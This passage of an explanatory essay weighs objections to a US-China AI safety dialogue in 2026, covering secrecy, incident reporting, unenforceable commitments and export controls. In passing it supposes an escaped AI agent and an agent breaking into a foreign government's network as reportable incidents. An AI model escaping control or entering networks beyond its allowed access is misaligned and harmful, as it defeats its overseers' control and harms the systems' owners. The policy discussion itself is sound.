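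Another objection is that talks would reveal secrets. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a channel would probably involve intellectual property theft. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, and Asia Society notes that Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

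Like a company's warning to its customers, an incident notice can give the time, the affected networks and how to recognise the agent without granting access to anything. Setting the reporting threshold is harder. Washington classified its own benchmark for models with advanced hacking abilities, partly because a published threshold could show what American agencies can do or detect. Officials therefore could not simply give Beijing that benchmark and promise to report anything above it. They could instead define reportable incidents by their effects, such as an agent entering a foreign government's network, which the victim can often see anyway.

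Some secrets would probably still leak, because engineers who meet every quarter will learn from each other's questions which failures worry the other side. Washington has to weigh that against the risk of an incident that neither government can explain to the other. The balance depends on the subject, and sharing a description of an escaped agent is easier to justify than sharing the test that found it.

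Kimmel also describes the complaint that talks replace action. Both governments may want to hold meetings to add an item to a summit statement or look responsible while they put off binding rules. In 2015 Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking, an agreement Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. A dialogue could also produce commitments that don't last and can't be enforced, and give politicians at home an excuse to wait.

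So far the evidence does not show that talks delayed American action. The White House issued its order on testing advanced models on 2 June, after Trump and Xi had agreed to talk and before their officials met. But this is only one case, and the order was voluntary. Critics could also say that a government with no wish to regulate would act the same with or without a dialogue. It is more practical to judge the channel by results that go beyond press releases, such as how many drills the two sides have held and how long replies took. If there are no such results after a year, the critics would have a good case for ending the meetings.

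Kimmel adds that the two governments may agree on words and mean different things by them. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may be thinking of protection against foreign technology as much as the safety of users. Even the name of the subject is unsettled. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) relays the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", although Beijing's text kept "AI". This objection favours regular meetings over quickly signed statements, because officials can use the meetings to work through actual incidents and find out whether they would classify them the same way.

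The last worry is that talks make the stronger side complacent. If the United States leads in AI and its officials trust the dialogue, they may relax export controls or security at the laboratories while China catches up. A rival would gain most from a dialogue that went smoothly and achieved nothing. This could happen even if Beijing does not plan it, because officials who run a dialogue for years tend to become attached to it and may overlook bad news.

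There is a real danger that talks will lead a government to relax, but in 2026 Washington tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants stricter export controls, says that even escalating them would not rule out cooperating with China on AI safety. Kimmel writes that Beijing may see ambitious safety deals as a hidden way to contain it, and Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a blockade. If each government suspects the other of using the talks to gain an advantage, neither is likely to relax much.

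American politicians also disagree about the talks, but not along party lines. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that he supported a dialogue. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department official, was open to one but wanted to see the details. Support from both parties would make the channel less likely to disappear with an administration, as the Geneva dialogue did. Its survival would also depend on whether it proved useful. A participant in the unofficial talks told Brookings that "no one wants to have a conversation for its own sake".
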